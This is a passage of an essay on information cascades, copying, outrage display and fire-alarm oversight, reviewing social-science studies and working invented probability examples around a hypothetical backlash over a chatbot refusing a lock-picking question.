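Goeree and colleagues ran the experiment with longer sequences of 20 or 40 people, and with clues that were right either five ninths or six ninths of the time. Cascades began in all 322 sequences, but only 25 sequences reached the end without anyone breaking away from a cascade. None of the 56 sequences with 40 people and the weaker clues did. In 84 percent of the breaks, the person who broke away held a clue that contradicted the cascade, so a break gave information to everyone who came later. When a cascade collapsed and a new one formed on the other side, the change was more often from wrong to right than the reverse.

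These findings are the best reason to doubt that a wrong crowd stays wrong. Goeree and colleagues explain them by assuming that people sometimes make mistakes, less often when they would lose more by it, and that everyone takes this into account. Every choice then carries some information, and in an endless sequence beliefs converge on the truth.

In the laboratory, however, each participant drew a new ball, which provided new evidence that could correct early mistakes. The two-thousandth person to see the lock-picking screenshot may have no evidence besides the screenshot. A backlash also lasts only days, which may not be long enough for it to correct itself.

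### Copying the first poster

In the basic model, everyone is equally well informed. If Ana's clue is even slightly more reliable than the others', and they know it, Ben follows her when his clue disagrees with hers instead of tossing a coin. Everyone after him also follows her, so the crowd's verdict is Ana's. If her clue is slightly less reliable than theirs, Ben uses his own, and later people can learn from both. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that the rest of the group can be better off when the first person to speak knows a little less than they do.

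Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, used a simpler model of copying, in which voters don't need to reason about each other. An opinion leader forms a judgment, and every other voter either copies it with some fixed probability or decides independently. In the lock-picking case, the leader would most naturally be the user who posted the screenshot and said that the policy allowed the question.

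The effect of copying is easy to work out when everyone, including the poster, has a competence of 0.6. Let c be the probability of copying. If the poster is right, the copiers are all right, as are 60 percent of the others, so most of the crowd is right. If the poster is wrong, the copiers are all wrong, and the proportion of the whole crowd that is right is only

(1 − c) × 0.6

When the poster is wrong, the majority of a huge crowd is right only if more than half of the people in it judge correctly, which requires c, the chance that a person copies the poster, to be less than one sixth. If people copy the poster more often than that, the majority is right exactly when the poster is right.

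| How often people copy | Share of crowd that is right, if poster is right | Share that is right, if poster is wrong | Chance that a majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 60% | over 0.999 |
| 10% of the time | 64% | 54% | over 0.99 |
| 20% of the time | 68% | 48% | 0.64 |
| 50% of the time | 80% | 30% | 0.60 |

Accuracy drops abruptly between the second and third rows. A crowd of 1,001 is almost infallible when people copy 10 percent of the time. When they copy 20 percent of the time, it is barely better than a single person, even though most of its members still make up their own minds.

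Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, derived the same limit for people of unequal competence choosing among any number of options. Suppose people deciding on their own favor the right option over any wrong one by an average margin of d. If the copying rate is below d/(d + 1), a large enough group is almost certain to be right, even if the leader is always wrong. At a competence of 0.6, the margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the limit is one sixth. The limit is one eleventh at a competence of 0.55 and three eighths at 0.8.

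People in this model can copy at different rates, because the result depends on their average rate. Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, used this to compare a group that copies less with one that knows more. By Karge's formula, if a crowd with a competence of 0.60 copies 10 percent of the time, cutting the copying to 2.5 percent helps as much as raising everyone's competence to 0.65. For a hard question, such as whether a policy covers a particular request, it may be easier to stop people from copying than to make them better judges.

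Karge and colleagues note that having more than one leader usually helps, since leaders can disagree. But when all the leaders make the same judgment together, they are equivalent to one leader. If five popular accounts repost the lock-picking screenshot with the user's claim attached, the crowd appears to have five leaders but is probably following only one judgment.

It can make sense to copy somebody who knows more. If the poster were right 90 percent of the time, anyone who is right 60 percent of the time would do better by copying. But if enough people do so, an onlooker can learn only what the poster thinks from their agreement. As Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) put it in *Independent Opinions?*, the majority is then no wiser than the opinion leader. The user who posted the lock-picking screenshot is an unusual leader, because that person is the only one who saw the earlier part of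 the conversation and is also the one with a grievance.

In principle, the size of the majority could show whether the poster was right. With copying at 20 percent, 68 percent of the crowd would call the refusal a breach if the poster was right, but only 52 percent if the poster was wrong. To use this difference, an onlooker would need to know the copying rate and everyone's competence, and would have to hear from the people who disagreed. A thread made up almost entirely of condemnations would look about the same whether the poster was right or wrong.

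### One screenshot as evidence

In the models so far, each person has their own clue, but many people in a backlash have only the screenshot. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyzes a jury in this position. Every juror sees the same evidence in court, and the law forbids them to use any other, so that evidence is a common cause of all their votes.

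In this model, a competent juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, which does not mean that the juror usually finds the truth. The ideal observer reasons perfectly but sees only the evidence, and so can still be wrong. For example, if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the best possible interpretation may be that this person is guilty.

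Dietrich and List proved that as the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. The probability that the majority is correct therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The competence-sensitive theorem has the same kind of ceiling, but this one depends only on the evidence, so more skillful jurors could not raise it.

It also limits how confident an onlooker can be, as an invented example for screenshots shows. When a refusal is a breach, let the cropped screenshot point to a breach 90 percent of the time. When the refusal complies with the policy, let it point to a breach 40 percent of the time, because the crop often leaves out the reason. If breach and no breach were equally likely to begin with, then even a unanimous crowd of any size cannot make the probability of a breach higher than

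0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69

If only 30 percent of refusals that people complain about were breaches, the limit would be 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.28), or 0.49, so even if the crowd were unanimous, the probability of a breach would be only about one half. Dietrich and List make the same point about criminal trials. If the law requires a probability of guilt above 0.95, even a unanimous jury of ten million may not be enough to justify a conviction.

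A few verdicts bring the probability of a breach close to its limit. In the example with even odds, ten unanimous verdicts from people who interpret the screenshot correctly 60 percent of the time raise it to 0.687. Further verdicts, however many, can add only half a percentage point.

Dietrich and List contrast this jury with an imaginary one in which each juror views the crime scene from a different position and finds a separate piece of evidence. Adding jurors then adds evidence, and Condorcet's theorem could apply. A backlash to the screenshot resembles the courtroom jury unless people bring evidence that wasn't in the screenshot, as the imaginary jurors would.

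### Songs, comments and estimates

Three well-known experiments on social influence from the decade after 2005 found that seeing other people's opinions changes a group's judgments, but they differ on how much harm this does.

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided at random among eight "worlds" and could also see how many times people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and the same kind of visitor, so any difference between the worlds had to come from chance and from people's influence on each other.

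Showing listeners download counts made popular songs more popular, and made it harder to predict which songs would become popular. The best songs, as judged by people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. One song ranked 26th among people who saw no counts, but came first in one group that saw them and 40th in another.

Taste in music has no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't measure whether crowds are right. It is more relevant to which screenshots become backlashes. Users post many complaints about refusals, and if attention behaves like downloads, a refusal that attracts thousands of replies may not be much worse than one that attracts three. The size of a backlash would then be a poor guide to how serious the behavior was, except perhaps in extreme cases.

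Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, studied a setting closer to that of a backlash. On a news site where users vote comments up or down, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive a false up-vote, a false down-vote or, in most cases, no added vote. A false up-vote made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25 percent on average. A false down-vote had no lasting effect, because enough later users voted the comment up to offset it.

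The experiment's finding that up-votes snowballed may apply to condemnation as well as praise, because condemnation in a backlash usually arrives as a post that other people can approve. Someone who likes the sentence "this chatbot broke its own rules" is casting an up-vote. The experiment is therefore some evidence that an angry post's early likes increase its later ones, though the researchers did not study angry posts specifically, and the effect varied by topic.

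Neither experiment had correct answers to compare with the crowd's. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students factual questions with numerical answers, such as the length of a border or the number of crimes in a year. The students worked in groups of 12, gave five successive estimates for each question, and were paid for accuracy. Between rounds, depending on the condition, they saw none of the others' estimates, the group's average, or every individual estimate.

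When the students could see other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the groups did not become more accurate. Their agreement looked like knowledge but came only from seeing each other's answers. Agreement among the replies to a screenshot could mislead people in the same way, including the people who write them.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola found in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017) that influence can improve a group's estimates. More than 1,300 people estimated quantities, such as the number of candies in a jar, and then revised their answers after seeing the average answer of their connections. In some groups everyone had the same number of connections. In others, one person was connected to everybody, and the rest saw only that person's answer.

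The groups with equal connections became more accurate. People whose first answers were far off changed them more than people whose first answers were close, so the average moved toward the truth. In the centralized groups, the average moved toward the central person's answer. This tended to make the average more accurate if that answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and less accurate otherwise.

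These results are compatible with those of Lorenz and colleagues if the effect of social influence depends on who influences whom and whether people who know more keep to their estimates. A backlash that starts from one post looks more like the centralized network, because thousands of people see the same caption and few see each other's first thoughts. Small groups of users who discussed the refusal and each judged it independently would be closer to the equal network. But a verdict doesn't allow the partial correction that an estimate does. Somebody who guesses 900 candies and then 700 has moved toward the truth, whereas if somebody becomes less sure of a breach and still says "breach", the count of verdicts stays the same.

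### Availability cascades

In a pure information cascade, people's only motive is to be right. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a process in which people have other motives too. They started from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. When one person voices a concern, others find it more plausible because they have heard it. They repeat it, which makes it even easier to recall, so a belief can spread widely on very little evidence.

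Kuran and Sunstein combined this habit with two motives for repeating what others say. People may take others' statements as information, as Carla did with Ana's and Ben's. They may also want approval or fear disapproval, and so publicly endorse a belief they privately doubt. Kuran and Sunstein focused mainly on fears about health and the environment. Their leading case was Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built beside a chemical waste dump. They argued that the alarm there in the late 1970s went well beyond the evidence of harm. They used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists and journalists who understand the process and can start such a cascade on purpose.

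Both motives could affect replies to the lock-picking screenshot. Users who have seen ten screenshots of needless refusals this month will find another easy to believe, even though ten examples are weak evidence of how a chatbot handles millions of conversations. Someone who thinks the refusal complied with the policy may keep quiet to avoid being called a company shill, while others may post angry replies in the hope of approval.

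Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the cascade experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming to what others reported. They observed substantial cascades in that version, which suggests that such rewards matter.

Social pressure also makes a crowd harder to correct. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, conformity caused by sanctions grows stronger as more people join, whereas an information cascade is no stronger after a million followers than after one. New evidence that would break a cascade among people who want the right answer may do little among people who fear social sanctions. If the company publishes the whole lock-picking conversation, showing that the user had mentioned being locked out by a former wife, and the condemnations continue unchanged, the crowd's agreement probably had little to do with the evidence.

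### Replies, reasons and checks

In the cascade model, people see only what others chose. Bikhchandani and colleagues also considered a version in which people can see each other's clues. Every clue is then available to those who choose later, even if the person who had it went along with the majority, and a long enough run of contrary clues will correct a mistaken crowd. People who reply to a screenshot often do give reasons that others can check, such as a passage of the policy.

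This is the best objection to treating every backlash as a cascade. In their review *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) accept that watching other people can lead to efficient use of everyone's information, as well as to mistakes and, in a cascade, to a complete halt in learning. But stating a reason adds to the crowd's information only if the reason is new. If 400 people quote the same sentence of the policy, the crowd still has only one clue. Readers also see only some of the replies, and a platform that puts the most popular ones at the top may show them the same reason repeatedly.

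Several people may also share the screenshot in different places at about the same time, and each thread can develop its own cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues don't think people have to choose strictly one after another for a cascade to form, as long as enough of them choose after seeing others. Agreement between threads that formed separately is better evidence than agreement within one thread, though all of them may still depend on the same cropped screenshot.

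Unlike a juror, anyone in the crowd can also look for more evidence. A user can open the chatbot, ask how to pick an ordinary door lock, and post the answer. This brings the crowd closer to Dietrich and List's imaginary jury, in which every new member discovers new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar ideal case, in which doctors each run their own test on the same patient. It suggests that such a supply of new evidence may be the only way a huge group could become infallible.

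Repeating the lock question may not show whether the refusal broke the policy. If 20 users ask it and 19 get an answer, the refusal was unusual, but something earlier in the original conversation could still have justified it, and all 20 tests would have left that out. The company may also have changed the chatbot since the screenshot, which would affect every test. The users would learn more by repeating the whole conversation, but only the person who posted the screenshot can give it to them.

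A careful reader could therefore ignore the number of replies and list the separate pieces of evidence in the thread. A thread of 3,000 replies might contain one screenshot, two relevant policy passages, a locksmith's account of what shops sell openly, and 20 repeated tests. That list could still support a firm verdict, particularly if the original poster has shared the full conversation. If the list contains only the screenshot and its caption, the 3,000 replies provide little more evidence than the first few.

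## The view that online outrage is partly display

In the basic cascade model, Carla sets her own clue aside but still says what she believes, whereas people replying to the lock-picking screenshot may not. An angry reply earns likes and shows friends which side its author is on, so someone may post one without having thought much about whether the chatbot broke its rules. On this view, an angry post is partly an expression of its author's judgment and partly a display for its readers. The more display there is in a backlash, the less reliably a count of angry posts measures how many people judged the refusal to be a breach.

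Outrage is anger at a perceived moral violation, with blame for whoever seems responsible. An outraged person may be complaining about a policy rather than a breach of it.

### Likes, shares and learned outrage

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether people express more outrage when others reward it. To find outrage among millions of tweets, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on 26,000 labeled tweets from public controversies. Annotators had labeled a tweet as outrage if its author expressed feelings such as anger or disgust about a perceived moral violation and also blamed somebody or wanted to punish them. The classifier was right about 75 percent of the time, and agreed with expert annotators about as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

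They then collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's contested confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018, and the rest about a 2017 incident in which a United Airlines passenger was injured while being forced off an overbooked plane. If a user's outrage on one day brought twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. This estimate accounts for how much each user tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received.

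The effect is small, though Brady and colleagues point out that it could build up over time and that people with many followers can see their feedback rise by far more than 100 percent. They also found that recent likes had less influence on people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because those people had already learned what their followers rewarded. A two-day backlash leaves little time for such learning. If approval inflates the outrage in replies to the lock-picking screenshot, it is probably because many of the people replying acquired the habit of expressing outrage years ago.

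The researchers also estimated the politics of each user's followers and of the accounts the user followed. People in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than people in moderate networks, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's own ideology. But likes and shares had less influence on their outrage. Brady and colleagues suggest that people in extreme networks can see from their feeds that outrage is normal, so they don't need to learn this from likes.

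Angry people may prefer extreme networks, so these data can't show what causes what. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 120 people each, in a simulated version of Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. Some participants saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the others saw none. They then chose 30 times between posting an angry tweet and a neutral one on the same political topic, and after each choice they saw how many likes their tweet received. They could earn a bonus by collecting more likes.

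On the first choice, people tended to pick the tweet that matched the feed they had seen, whether angry or neutral. In the first experiment, angry tweets then brought more likes in both groups, and both groups learned to choose them more often. Likes had less effect on the group that had seen the angry feed, just as they had less effect on users in extreme networks. In the second experiment, people who had seen the neutral feed received more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those instead. People can therefore learn from likes to post neutral tweets as well as angry ones, but on real platforms outrage tends to attract more likes.

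Because participants could earn a bonus, they were not necessarily posting their own opinions. Brady and colleagues also say they measured expressions of outrage, not the emotion itself. The experiments are good evidence that an audience can change what people post, but they don't show how often people post condemnations they don't believe.

### The audience for a condemnation

Rotman, Weber and colleagues (2026) came closer to that question in *Beyond Moral Outrage*, which reports six studies with a total of 1,285 people. In one, participants read an offensive tweet about Barack Obama, rated their own anger, and said whether others in their social media feeds would find the tweet offensive. Angrier people were more likely to say they would condemn it on social media, but only if they thought others would be offended too. In another study, expecting others to take offense made people more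 likely to condemn a different tweet, but only if they were fairly offended themselves. Condemnation seems to require both real anger and a sympathetic audience. The researchers also report that people condemned mainly when they could do it publicly, and that condemning predicted which products they later chose.

Dolan (2025), in *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, describes an analysis of more than a million posts linking to Change.org petitions. Outrage helped the posts spread, but it didn't always persuade people to sign.

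If Rotman and colleagues are right, display affects who speaks more than whether they mean it. Suppose 1,000 people are equally annoyed by the lock-picking refusal, but 700 have friends who constantly complain about chatbots and 300 have friends who would roll their eyes at such complaints. Most of the condemnations will come from the 700. The same refusal could therefore cause a large backlash on one platform and a small one on another, even if people on both judged it alike.

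### How angry a crowd looks

Readers may also misjudge the anger in the posts they see. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked Twitter users how outraged they felt about messages they had just posted, and asked other people to judge the posters' outrage from the messages. The readers systematically judged the posters to be more outraged than the posters said they were, and people who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated more. In further experiments, participants who overestimated individuals' outrage also overestimated the whole group's, and thought its members more extreme and more hostile to the other side.

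Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, reanalyzed the data, corrected a processing error that had duplicated some observations, and reproduced all the reported effects. This is reassuring about the calculations, but a reanalysis can't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

The gap between authors and readers could exist because authors write more angrily than they feel, as the display view predicts, or because readers see anger that isn't there. In an interview carried by Nordot, Brady said that exaggeration by authors did not seem to explain the whole effect, but that the study was not designed to separate the two causes. Either would mislead an onlooker who judges how sure people are by the intensity of a backlash. Someone who writes "unbelievable, they broke their own policy again" under the lock-picking screenshot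 may be only mildly irritated and have only a vague idea of what the policy permits.

### Feeds that favor anger

Most large platforms use engagement ranking, ordering posts by how likely each user is to like, share, reply to or linger on them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users. One contained the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the other the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Users judged the algorithm's tweets angrier than the latest ones by 0.47 standard deviations, about half the typical variation between tweets in the second feed. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations. Yet users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm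 chose.

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Compared with showing the latest posts first, ranking posts by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. A third feed, which gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters, exposed users to less outrage than engagement ranking did, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election.

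Engagement ranking did not significantly change what the participants posted, liked or shared. The preprint *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports a stronger effect from four studies with 7,295 people in a simulated environment. Engagement ranking led those participants to overestimate how normal moral and emotional political posts were, which made them intend to post more such content. Intentions in a simulation are weaker evidence than two months of real behavior, so ranking probably affects which posts people see much more than what they write.

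This is still a problem for anyone counting replies. If ranking places the angriest posts about the lock-picking refusal at the top, readers will think nearly everybody is furious, even if most posts about it are mild. Somebody who replies "read the policy, this is allowed" may also help the complaint reach more people. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more* describes a study in which replies made up only 6.8 percent of participants' interactions on X but seemed to have a disproportionate influence on what the platform showed them next.

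### The dispute over moral contagion

Brady and colleagues reported in 2017 that each moral-emotional word in a tweet, such as "kill" or "compassion", was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. They called this moral contagion. If the effect is real, the posts that spread furthest in a backlash will tend to be the most moralized, whatever ranking the platform uses.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the 2017 result from the original data and applied the same method to six other sets of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six. They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. In five of the six sets, the number of these letters predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did. They argue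 that large sets of social media data are full of accidental correlations, and that researchers can reach very different results depending on which outliers they exclude and which other factors they adjust for.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a much larger replication of 849,266 observations. They registered their analysis in advance, which removes most of the freedom to choose a method that gives the desired result. Each moral-emotional word was associated with a 15 percent increase in sharing. When they combined 27 studies from five laboratories, the average was 12 percent. Moral contagion therefore seems to be real but weaker than the 2017 estimate. However, advance registration does not answer Burton and colleagues' complaint about correlations, because posts with moral-emotional words could have something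 else in common that makes people share them.

In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, a work in progress, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the three original datasets and Burton and colleagues' six, using a language model instead of a word list to identify moral content. They found a significant positive effect in seven of the nine datasets. For tweets about gun control, the word list showed no effect, but the language model showed moral tweets receiving almost four times as many retweets. This supports moral contagion, but also Burton and colleagues' warning that the answer depends heavily on the analyst's choices.

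The effect may depend on the subject too. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people framed an issue in terms of individuals, but that the effect weakened or reversed for questions of governance. A chatbot's refusal could resemble either case, since people may blame the chatbot, the company or the way the whole industry works.

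### Loyalty and payment

Partisan signaling is stating a judgment to show loyalty to a political side. A question about door locks isn't obviously political, but it could become so if a well-known politician reposted the screenshot as proof that the company despises people like his voters. Supporters who had never read the policy might then say that the chatbot broke it.

Democrats and Republicans often answer factual questions differently, even when the facts are on record. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs*, tested whether people believe the partisan answers they give. According to Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), some participants in the first of two experiments only answered political questions, while others also entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, with a better chance of winning for each correct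 answer. In the second, the researchers also paid for "don't know" answers. Small payments for correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between the parties. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the apparent gulf in beliefs "may be more illusory than real". They also found that people often recognize how little they know.

Paid participants may give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct, whatever they believe. Paying for "don't know" reduces this concern, because participants had nothing to gain from that answer unless they were unsure. Payment for accuracy may also help explain why Becker and colleagues' partisan crowds improved. People who reply to a screenshot aren't paid to be right, and few would bother to post "I haven't read the policy, so I don't know."

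A simple calculation shows how much signaling weakens a stated verdict. Suppose that half the people replying to the lock-picking screenshot would say "breach" whatever they thought, and the rest honestly report a judgment that is right 60 percent of the time. If there was a breach, 80 percent will say "breach", which is the loyal half plus 60 percent of the others. If there was no breach, 70 percent will still say it. Each "breach" verdict then multiplies the odds of a breach by only 0.8/0.7, or 1.14. If everyone were honest, it would multiply them by 1.5. With a loyal share s and a competence of p among the others, the factor is

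[s + (1 − s) · p] / [s + (1 − s) · (1 − p)]

The table applies this formula at a competence of 0.6. The last column assumes that breach and no breach were equally likely beforehand and that the judgments are independent, so that only the signaling changes from row to row. (These figures are invented.)

| Share who say "breach" regardless | Say "breach" if there was one | Say "breach" if there was none | Factor for each "breach" verdict | Odds after ten "breach" verdicts |
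|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 1.50 | 58 to 1 |
| A quarter | 70% | 55% | 1.27 | 11 to 1 |
| Half | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Three quarters | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 1.8 to 1 |

In this example, a verdict of "no breach" divides the odds of a breach by 1.5 however many loyalists there are, because only people who report their own judgment give it. When half the crowd is loyal, it takes about three "breach" verdicts to offset one "no breach". An onlooker can't observe the share of loyalists directly, but can look for people who speak against their own side. If a regular defender of the company reads the policy and concedes that the refusal broke it, that is stronger evidence than another condemnation from someone who condemns the company every week.

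### Private agreement and the severity shift

People agree about what is outrageous even when they have no audience, so outrage is not only display. In *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked 899 people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases involving punitive damages, money that a defendant pays as punishment. The participants largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's actions were and how severe the punishment should be. The researchers also estimated the decisions of juries made up of only men, only women or only wealthy people, and found that the agreement held across social groups.

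When participants had to name a sum of money, their answers were much more erratic. A rating scale has a maximum but a sum of money doesn't, so two people who agree on how severe a punishment should be can name very different amounts. The awards also depended heavily on how badly the plaintiff had been hurt and how large the firm was. A large AI company might therefore face harsher demands than a small one over the same refusal.

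These results partly support people who defend a backlash. If 100 people separately rated the lock-picking refusal as outrageous, another 100 would probably do the same, so the anger would not depend on who replied first. But the participants all read the same descriptions, and they agreed about how bad the conduct was. People could agree just as closely that a refusal was infuriating even when the policy required it.

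*Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) reports an experiment with more than 500 mock juries drawn from over 3,000 citizens. Each juror made a private judgment before the jury deliberated. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of their members' private judgments, which the researchers called a severity shift. They attributed it to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. Deliberation also made the awards even more erratic. When juries used a rating scale instead of dollars, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

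Demands to punish a company resemble awards in dollars, because they have no upper limit. Under the lock-picking screenshot, one person might ask for an apology and another for a refund, and by evening people could be demanding that the company fire whoever wrote the rule. Anyone who says "it's a door lock, calm down" risks sounding like an apologist. Unlike mock juries, online crowds don't have to agree on anything, so the shift toward harsher demands may not be the same size. But if it happens at all, the harshest demands will partly reflect the discussion rather than people's first reaction to the refusal. Harsher demands are also not evidence of a breach.

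### Apt and sincere anger

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that anger can be a fitting response to a real wrong even when it is counterproductive. Victims of injustice who are told to calm down because anger will hurt their cause may still have reason to be angry, even if the warning is correct. By the same reasoning, whether anger at a chatbot is apt depends on what the chatbot or its developer did, not on whether the angry person enjoyed the likes.

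A post that earns likes can also be sincere. A locksmith who is tired of people treating his trade as a cover for burglary might get 2,000 likes for an angry reply and mean every word. Likes may also reward accuracy, if readers approve of the person who finds the relevant passage of the policy. *Outrage is motivated and nuanced*, a letter responding to research that linked outrage with misinformation, points out that outrage predicted more sharing of trustworthy news than of misinformation in some of that research.

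People are also poor judges of each other's motives. *Biased Motive Inferences of Online Outrage Undermine Cross-Partisan Conversations* reports three studies with 1,897 people. Participants usually said that they and their political allies expressed outrage to raise awareness or inspire action, while their opponents tended to think the aim was to shame or troll. People may describe their own motives too favorably, but an onlooker who dismisses an angry crowd as performers could be making the same mistake as the opponents. The display view is a reason to give less weight to the number of condemnations, but not to ignore what any particular person says, especially if others can check it.

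Sincere anger can still be based on a factual mistake. One of the controversies that Brady and colleagues used to train their classifier began in January 2019, when a video appeared to show high school students in "Make America Great Again" hats harassing a Native American man in Washington. After the video went viral, further footage suggested a more complicated encounter, and several media outlets issued retractions. Many people who condemned the students were probably sincere, and their anger would have been apt if the first video had shown the whole encounter.

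For the lock-picking refusal, the full conversation could serve the same purpose as the further footage. If it includes the remark about the former wife, some people might decide that their anger was misplaced. Others might stay angry, and their anger would be apt if they think no policy should treat a man as a suspect because his marriage has ended, but their complaint would be about the policy.

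## The view that a backlash is an alarm and not a verdict

A company can look into what a crowd is angry about without assuming the crowd is right. On this view, the replies to the lock-picking screenshot are a good reason to read the whole conversation and the relevant rule, but they don't justify announcing a breach before anyone has done so.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The comparison with alarms comes from a dispute about whether the US Congress neglected its duty to supervise government agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that Congress preferred a form of supervision that took less effort. Under police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. Under fire-alarm oversight, it helps citizens and interest groups watch the agencies, and it responds to their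 complaints. Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to American Political Process*, lists ways Congress does this, including giving people access to information and the right to challenge an agency's decisions in court. Legislators like alarms because other people do the monitoring and because the complaints concern things voters care about.

A developer patrols a chatbot by sampling conversations or running tests, such as the suite of scenarios that Guo and Wolfe built for OpenAI's Model Spec. A developer with millions of conversations a day cannot study many of them closely, but users already read the answers they get. When a user posts a bad answer, they do some of the developer's monitoring.

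Somebody still has to take the trouble to complain. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, point out that people who stay informed about politicians supply a public good, so everyone else is tempted to leave the work to them. Anger may help overcome that temptation. In 2018 the psychologists Victoria Spring, Daryl Cameron and Mina Cikara argued that critics of outrage had overlooked its benefits. According to The Psychologist, the main one is that outrage motivates people to act together and to make sacrifices to help others. In a study they cited, described by Penn State, women read that most men hold hostile sexist beliefs. The women who became angry were more likely to say they would join collective action for equal pay, and more likely to take part in political action later. Anger can also signal to others that their peers consider something unjust.

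This is decent evidence that anger gets people to raise alarms, but it doesn't show whether the alarms are correct. The women would presumably have been just as angry if the claims they read about men had been false. Political action also takes more effort than reposting a screenshot, so the study may overstate how much online anger accomplishes.

### From 10 percent to 40 percent

An invented example shows how much an alarm can be worth. Take 1,000 disputed outputs, meaning outputs that at least one user has publicly called a breach. Suppose that 100 of them really are breaches. Backlashes follow 30 percent of the breaches and 5 percent of the other 900 outputs, which makes 30 backlashes about breaches and 45 about outputs that complied with the developer's policy. The probability that a backlash concerns a real breach is therefore

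30 / (30 + 45) = 0.40

A backlash raises the probability of a breach from 10 percent to 40 percent, so announcing a breach after every backlash would be wrong 60 percent of the time, and dismissing every backlash would be wrong 40 percent of the time. A backlash is still useful as an alarm, because a reviewer who checks the 75 outputs that caused backlashes will find 30 breaches, about four times the seven or eight they would find by checking 75 of the 1,000 outputs at random.

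If b is the proportion of disputed outputs that are breaches, h the rate of backlashes after breaches and f the rate after compliant outputs, the general formula is

b · h / [b · h + (1 − b) · f]

| Breaches per 1,000 disputed outputs | Backlash rate after a breach | Backlash rate after a compliant output | Backlashes that concern a breach | Probability of a breach, given a backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
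| 100 | 30% | 5% | 30 of 75 | 40% |
| 20 | 30% | 5% | 6 of 55 | 11% |
| 200 | 30% | 5% | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| 100 | 15% | 5% | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| 100 | 60% | 5% | 60 of 105 | 57% |
| 100 | 30% | 10% | 30 of 120 | 25% |
| 100 | 30% | 1% | 30 of 39 | 77% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 30 of 300 | 10% |

In the last row, a backlash is equally likely whether or not there was a breach, so it provides no evidence either way, however angry people are. Even if every breach caused a backlash, the probability that a given backlash followed a breach would reach only 69 percent if 5 percent of compliant outputs also caused backlashes. That probability could approach certainty only if backlashes about compliant outputs became very rare.

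Nobody knows the real values of h and f, and a ratio of six to one may well be too high. In the basic cascade model the ratio was only about 1.7 to one, and a backlash would then raise a probability of 10 percent to just 16 percent.

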